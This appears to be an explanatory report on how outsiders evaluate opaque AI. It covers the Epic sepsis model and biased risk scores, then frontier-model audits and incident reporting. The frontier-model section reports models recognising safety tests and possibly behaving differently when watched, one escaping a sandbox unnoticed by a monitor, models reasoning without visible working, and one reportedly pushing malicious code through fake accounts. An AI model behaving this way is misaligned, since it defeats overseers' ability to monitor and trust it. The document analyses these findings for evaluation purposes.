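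In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test that needed only the model's scores and the hospital's records. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They used diagnostic codes, signs of organ failure and federal surveillance criteria to decide which patients had developed sepsis. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers discarded scores from after sepsis had begun.

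The Michigan researchers used the same measure of ranking as in the credit score example. Epic listed 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. The researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

The alerts also performed poorly. At a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model missed 1,709 (67%) and caught 843. About one in eight flagged stays therefore involved sepsis. Doctors had already spotted many of those cases. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

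Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but much of the gap between its results and the researchers' came from a disagreement about what to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given how the company defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had in effect learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

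A later Michigan study measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model using predictions from different parts of the hospital stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that accuracy was 87% with predictions from the whole stay, 62% with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and drugs, those orders raise the score, so the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspected. The researchers could detect this pattern without the model's formula, though the formula would have shown more directly which inputs were responsible.

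Results also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first model's scores for ranking risk in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in the hospitals that arguably needed it most, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

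### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Each hospital could also adjust the new version using data from its own past patients.

The first large outside test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The old model kept running in the background, so the study could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site. Its ranking measure ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that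 Epic had reported for the new model.

The sites still differed a good deal. To compare them, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | Ranking measure | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
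| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer alerts but missed many more cases. The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early, so the researchers excluded these patients. If they had been included, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan in advance (0.6 × 0.7), although no tool could have given much warning of sepsis that began so soon.

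False alarms also remained common, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The new model may look better than it is, because the definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since recorded rates of sepsis did not change when the new model came into use. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

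The two versions are opaque for different reasons. The first added up weighted facts about the patient (logistic regression), so, like a traditional credit score, it was opaque mainly because its formula was secret. The second combines many small decision trees and would be hard to follow even if hospitals had the formula. It is still the better tool, and hospitals know this because someone compared its scores with patients' outcomes.

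However, outsiders took about three years to publish a thorough test of the first version and nearly four to publish one of the second. The tests had a limited effect, and by Epic's count more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025. These organisations would struggle to argue in court that the model's weaknesses were unforeseeable.

### What researchers needed to explain a biased score

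The sepsis researchers mostly measured how well a model worked. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues went further in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), showing why a commercial risk score disadvantaged Black patients and how its maker could fix it.

Health systems used the score to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

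The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted what a patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to care. The score predicted cost accurately for both groups, so checking it against costs alone would have revealed nothing wrong, much as with the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk.

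Obermeyer and colleagues worked with more data than most outsiders can get, and used different parts of it for different steps.

| Step | Data it required |
|---|---|
| Showing that Black patients were sicker at the same score | Each patient's score and self-reported race, with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from health records |
| Finding the cause | The outcome the algorithm predicted, and insurance claims showing what each patient actually cost |
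| Testing a remedy | The algorithm's inputs, such as earlier diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, for training new models to predict other outcomes |

None of the three steps required reading the algorithm's weights. A hospital could carry out the first with black-box access and its own records. The second required outside-the-box access, in this case a fact about how the developer had built the algorithm. In the third, the researchers trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

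After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Together they tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new version reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

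Doctors had not corrected the bias themselves. They saw details from patients' records and decided whether to enrol many of those who scored below the automatic cut-off. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the sickest patients at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Requiring a clinician to review each output would therefore have done little good here. Each decision may have looked reasonable, and the pattern appeared only when someone compared thousands of them.

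A large part of the problem with both the sepsis model and the risk score was the outcome the developer chose to predict. "Sepsis risk" on a product sheet may mean the risk that a doctor will order antibiotics, and "health needs" may mean expected medical bills. A buyer can ask which outcome a tool predicts without seeing any code.

### How little evidence most devices come with

Most AI devices reach American hospitals with much less evidence than the Swedish software now has. For a study published in 2025, researchers read the FDA's public summaries for the 691 devices on its list of AI devices cleared by July 2023. Only six summaries reported a randomized trial, which is 0.9% of the total. The researchers give the share as 1.6% because they count only the 368 devices whose summaries described a study design.

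The summaries also lacked basic facts. Only 53 mentioned prospective data, collected after the study began, and three reported patient outcomes. Only 31 described the demographics of the study's participants, so a hospital could seldom tell whether those participants resembled its own patients. About three-quarters did not state the device's sensitivity.

The main reason is that the FDA cleared 668 of the 691 devices as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which does not always require new clinical evidence. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI.

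The FDA may have seen evidence that is missing from the public summary, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on a device has only what the maker or the agency publishes. The number of devices had passed 1,450 by the end of 2025 and keeps growing, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which reviews research on AI governance in hospitals, found that performance in use often did not match what approval had suggested, and that hospitals and regulators made too little use of continuous monitoring.

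### What hospital and radiology bodies ask for

Professional bodies have responded with guidance that hospitals can follow without access to a model's internals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to set up a body that oversees AI, to find out from vendors how they tested a tool and looked for bias, and to consider whether the tests included patients like their own. It also asks them to monitor tools in use, more closely where the risk is higher.

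The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation. Still, the Joint Commission's ordinary standards shape how hospitals work, and a patient's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does. Many hospitals have yet to test their predictive tools locally, so following even this modest guidance would change their practice.

The American College of Radiology started ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for imaging departments, in 2024. A department must keep an inventory of its algorithms, document how it chose them and what it uses them for, train its staff, monitor how the algorithms perform, and contribute to the college's national registry. The programme goes further than the Joint Commission's guidance on local evidence because it requires departments to keep measuring their tools after installing them. Such monitoring suits radiology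 because many AI findings can be compared with a radiologist's report or a later biopsy.

The college has also drawn up a practice parameter on AI. Its practice parameters typically cover staff qualifications, documentation and quality control, and open with a warning that they are not inflexible rules and should not be used to establish a legal standard of care. Radiologists, like anaesthetists today, may be wary of giving plaintiffs new evidence to use against them, but a court may still hear expert evidence about what a parameter recommends.

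### The right to review the basis of a recommendation

American law comes closest to requiring an explanation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Opaque software that fails this test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence about it before it goes on sale.

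The effect depends on what "basis" means. If it meant the calculation behind each recommendation, hardly any complex model could qualify. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) mostly treats it as a matter of documentation. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which clinicians and patients;
- which inputs it needs, and how good they must be;
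- the general method, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies, including any groups for whom the software is untested or unreliable;
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing or unexpected data.

These recommendations apply to software of any complexity, including proprietary software. The FDA does not ask for weights or source code, but it says clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is easier to show for a tool that matches patients to a written guideline than for a neural network. Overall, the FDA's reading is closer to London's view than to Rudin's, because it lets clinicians review the basis for the software's output by judging the evidence that the software works.

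The FDA is stricter about software used for urgent decisions, because clinicians under pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests and cannot review it in an emergency. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from facts such as smoking and blood pressure may escape active regulation, but may be regulated if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of FDA slides from March 2026, also lists as a regulated device software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm. This closely resembles how hospitals use Epic's model, although the guidance is not binding and does not classify particular products. Software that analyses medical images, such as the mammography AI, is a device regardless of how well its output is explained.

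The criterion does not require hospitals to test anything themselves. The documents it calls for would help a doctor notice that a tool's developers had studied patients unlike hers, but they might not show that the tool performs badly on her wards. Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model included accuracy figures, but Michigan's doctors learned how little those figures applied to their patients only when their colleagues checked them.

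## Third-party evaluation of general-purpose AI models

The Michigan researchers could check Epic's sepsis model because it had one task and hospital records showed which patients had developed sepsis. A general-purpose model has many uses, and for much of its work there is no record of correct answers. Outside evaluators have to write their own tests, and how much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see. They also tend to look for public dangers, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, and rarely for the errors that would worry a solicitor or a nurse.

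### What each level of access reveals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box and outside-the-box access as well as black-box access. An evaluator with only black-box access finds failures only among the inputs she thinks to try. She usually can't test a product's parts separately, so when it refuses a dangerous request, she may not know whether the model or a separate filter blocked it. When she does find a failure, she learns little about its cause.

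Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a middle level, grey-box access, at which evaluators see some of a model's internal numbers. These may include the probability that the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question dangerously with a probability of 0.1%. An evaluator who asks it 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer:

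0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If she can read the probabilities, she gets the 0.1% from a single run.

White-box access lets an evaluator search for failures more systematically. She can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to guide her search for inputs on which the model fails. She can also train the model further to find out whether it has an ability that it does not normally show. Finding nothing this way is better evidence than finding nothing by guesswork, but it still can't prove that there was nothing to find.

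Evaluators often learn where to look through outside-the-box access. Obermeyer's team, for example, needed to know that the risk score predicted costs in order to explain why it was biased. For a general-purpose model, useful information includes the developer's test results, the settings used to get them, and what the developer knows about weaknesses in its safeguards.

The levels serve the four jobs of inspection unequally.

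| Job | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures in untried cases | Finds failures among the inputs tested | Makes the search more efficient | Shows what the developer never tested |
| Revealing hidden changes | Repeated inputs may show a change in behaviour | Comparing weights shows any change to the model | Version records also cover filters and instructions |
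| Explaining a single error | Shows whether the error recurs | Traces part of the cause | Logs show what the system received and did |
| Showing who was at fault | Helps very little | Helps very little | Shows what the developer knew, and when |

If a profession could ask developers for only one kind of access, documents would probably be the best choice. But developers write most of these documents, and evaluators often cannot verify what developers tell them.

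The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access with substantial information would suit a big improvement in capability. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the evaluators' findings.

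### Obstacles to testing

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe several other obstacles. Limits on how many questions evaluators may send can leave them with too few results for statistical significance. If they have to test the commercial product, its safety filters may hide what the underlying model can do. The developer may also replace the model before they finish, and then they can't tell whether a new result comes from the model or from their own test. Nobody can repeat an evaluation once that version of the model is gone, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to superseded models.

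Developers have some reason to be careful about access, because an evaluator who sees a model's probabilities can work out details of its design, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Access has improved in places. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the raw reasoning that these models wrote before answering.

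An evaluator who only queries a model from outside can't assess risks that depend on how the developer runs it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of an employee. METR first tried this at Anthropic in early 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

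Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed findings at least every three months. Evaluators who stay all year can track changes to a model that would otherwise spoil a single test.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They wrote in January 2026, before METR's first embedded assessment, that the lowest level was the best anyone had achieved and that the top two were not yet feasible. They also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. A law firm could then see that a finding about last month's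 version no longer applied.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests and the model passes them all. The rule of thumb for rare side effects puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 3,000 passes in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

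This assumes that the tests are independent, but evaluators often write one scenario and then vary the details. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 30 variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth

3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 441

independent tests. The upper limit rises to about 0.7%, or nearly 7,000 failures in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is harder to check. Suppose a tenth of a law firm's requests involve contracts of over 100 pages, and the model fails on 5% of those and on nothing else. If the evaluator never tested a long contract, the model would pass every test but fail on 0.5% of the firm's requests, five times the calculated limit. Another 3,000 tests of the same sort would halve that limit without changing the real failure rate.

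Testers of mammography software can avoid much of this problem by using scans from women who come in for screening. For a general-purpose model, the developer may have records of how people use it, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't. Even a perfectly representative sample of users' requests would contain few long contracts.

### Models that recognise a test

The biggest difference from drug trials is that a general-purpose model may recognise that it is being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

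Anthropic ran automated tests of Mythos 5.2's behaviour and used white-box tools to look inside the model for signs that it was aware of being tested, including when it had not said so. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these results from Anthropic's published account of the model.

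The 96% and the 43% are compatible, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour and because the two organisations ran different tests. An outsider with black-box access could not have produced Anthropic's figure, because she sees only the suspicions the model writes down.

Outsiders most need to know how much this awareness changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers hardly any estimate of it. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96% of 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, but may not otherwise. Only the other 120 tests are then evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it passes those too, the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is about 3/120, or 2.5%. That is 25,000 failures in a million uses, compared with 1,000 in the simple calculation. If awareness makes no difference, the limit stays at 1,000.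 AISI's figure includes cases in which the model only considered that it might be in a test, so the true limit may well be much closer to 1,000, but nobody has shown that it is.

The same doubt applies to favorable test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or test awareness. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence in the safety of its models.

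According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test, so evaluators can reduce the problem by making their tests more realistic.

Evaluators have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming less informative as models solve harder problems without writing any down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without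 writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

AISI also asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safety protections switched off, escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

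A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when the test measures ordinary mistakes. A model that invents a court case because it lacks reliable information about the real one does not gain that information by recognising the test, though it may check its work more thoroughly. A law firm can therefore trust a count of invented citations more than a test of whether the model would ever mislead its users on purpose.

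### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

Some of the information that outsiders lack is in documents a company has already written. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models. According to a personal website's description of the report (ai.rud.is, 2026), an automated monitor checked roughly half of the text that Anthropic's internal AI agents processed, and researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand. The company admitted that the monitoring had gaps but described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version.

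In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version, however carefully, would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

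METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not examine the monitoring system. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

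METR got much deeper access for its next study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. However, the public saw less of the evidence than it had for the previous study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was still free to disclose that the redacted material had been important to its findings.

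The deeper access led to a published disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even evaluators with access to confidential documents can rely on experience after release. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

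Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, thinks that evaluators' verdicts are no basis for shared standards. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then try the same precautions, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality and would have auditors publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do.

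The choice between these views depends largely on whether evaluators agree on methods. People can rely on an auditor's verdict on a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. Cotra points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A verdict would be more useful on narrower questions, such as how often a model invents a citation, provided the evaluators explained how they counted.

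### Who pays the evaluators, and who can make them leave

An evaluator who depends on a developer for money may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They propose a body to oversee auditors, similar to the one that inspects American accounting firms, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

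According to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its study of AI research. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its equity.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies in ways that are not financial. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

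The argument about power seems right, since a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner. The argument about social ties is harder to judge. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including the one about the company's monitoring, but nobody knows what an evaluator with weaker ties to the company would have found in the same documents.

A legal duty would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Companies that sign the European code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Charnock and colleagues also cite a 2026 Illinois measure, SB 315, as a regulatory requirement. Section 10(d) requires large developers of frontier models to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with that section. The section also requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they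 use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

An auditor could find that a company fully complies with its public commitments even if its model invents court cases every day. Professionals would still get some value from knowing whether the developer keeps its promises, but a yearly audit may be several versions behind the model they use.

### What a professional can take from an evaluation

A lawyer who wants to use a model to summarise contracts will find almost nothing about contracts in these evaluations, but they can still help her choose a supplier. She can see whether a developer lets outsiders test its models, how much it allows them to publish, and whether it fixes the weaknesses they find. Before relying on a result, she should check which version the evaluators tested and under what conditions. She should also be wary of any vendor that presents a low risk of catastrophe as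 evidence that its model summarises accurately.

Testing how well a model summarises contracts requires only black-box access. A firm could take 60 old contracts whose important clauses its lawyers already know, have the model summarise them, and count the summaries with serious omissions. If there are none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the omission rate is about 3/60, or 5%. The firm would still need to check the summaries, but they may be useful as first drafts. If six of the 60 have serious omissions, the firm has learned more about its own risk than it would have from an audit of the developer.

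The firm should use contracts it has never published, because a model may have been trained on public documents. It should also check that its duty of confidentiality allows the test. The sample should include the long and badly drafted contracts. A professional body could ask fifty firms to run the same test and publish the method with the combined results. These would cover 3,000 contracts, a much more realistic mix than an outside evaluator could make up.

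## Incident reports, from aviation to lawyers' invented citations

Testers find only the failures they think to look for. Incident reports can reveal others, because they come from people who were using a tool for real work when it caused harm or nearly did. But reporting an incident often means admitting a mistake, so many people don't do it. American aviation found a way to overcome this reluctance fifty years ago. Lawyers learned about AI's invented citations without any reporting scheme, because the mistakes were exposed in open court.

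### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and barely missed the mountain. United had quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

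The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, opened a reporting scheme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, that a different body had to receive the reports. The union suggested NASA, which has no such powers. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

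Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and it gives the reporter some protection, so pilots have a selfish reason to report honest mistakes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still record a violation that a pilot reports, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she has had no other violation in the past five years, and she sends the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that reveals a lack of competence.

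Suppose a pilot nearly takes a wrong turn because of confusing markings at an airport. She fills in an online form, and two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. They may phone her for details. When they finish, they return the part of the form with her name, which she can use as proof that she reported, and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymous version to whoever can fix it.

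NASA sent such a notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport in 2023. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that crews might have trouble seeing the markings in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use. Another notice that year led the FAA to discover that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle.

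By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports, but NASA cannot order anyone to act on the alerts.

### Whether ASRS prevents accidents

The evidence for ASRS consists mostly of corrections like these. Some probably prevented accidents, though nobody can say how many. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also acquired ground-proximity alarms, better simulators and more reliable engines. The whole country got ASRS at once, so there is no comparison group. Researchers had the same problem with the Harvard anaesthesia rules.

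The number of reports does not settle the matter either. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, although flying had not become more dangerous. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft. In general,

R = N × p × r

where R is the number of reports, N is the number of flights or other uses, p is the chance that something goes wrong in each, and r is the share of those events that somebody reports. A reporting scheme supplies R. Without N, the denominator, and some idea of r, nobody can work out p, which is what a user wants to know.

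ASRS is good at finding specific hazards. One clear report about a misleading chart is enough reason to correct it, no matter how many pilots have used it safely.

### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Lawyers worked out a rule for generative AI without a system of this kind. It began when a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hit his knee. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts and did not know the federal law involved. He used ChatGPT for his research, and in March 2023 a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the result without reading any of the cases it cited.

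Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. According to Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Mata's lawyers responded with excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. One supposed decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death and became a claim by a man the airline had refused to board. Its docket number belonged to a different case. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not genuine.

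Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He assumed the case was unpublished or hard to get, and testified, "I just never thought it could be made up."

In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that he also made them write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they kept defending the invented cases after others had questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

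Castel's evidence was the law reports, a court clerk's answer and the lawyers' testimony, so he did not need to know how ChatGPT works.

### How the duty to check became a professional rule

Thirteen months later, the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest professional body for American lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512. The opinion does not bind courts, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. The committee said lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but need not become experts in generative AI. They must also check the tool's output. How much checking is required depends on the tool and the task, and for a court filing it includes every citation.

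The committee also applied other familiar duties. A lawyer should get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. If a tool drafts in minutes what used to take hours, she may bill only for the time she spends. Managing lawyers must set clear policies for their firms. Lawyers can do all this without access to the model's internals, although to protect confidentiality they need to know what the vendor does with their data.

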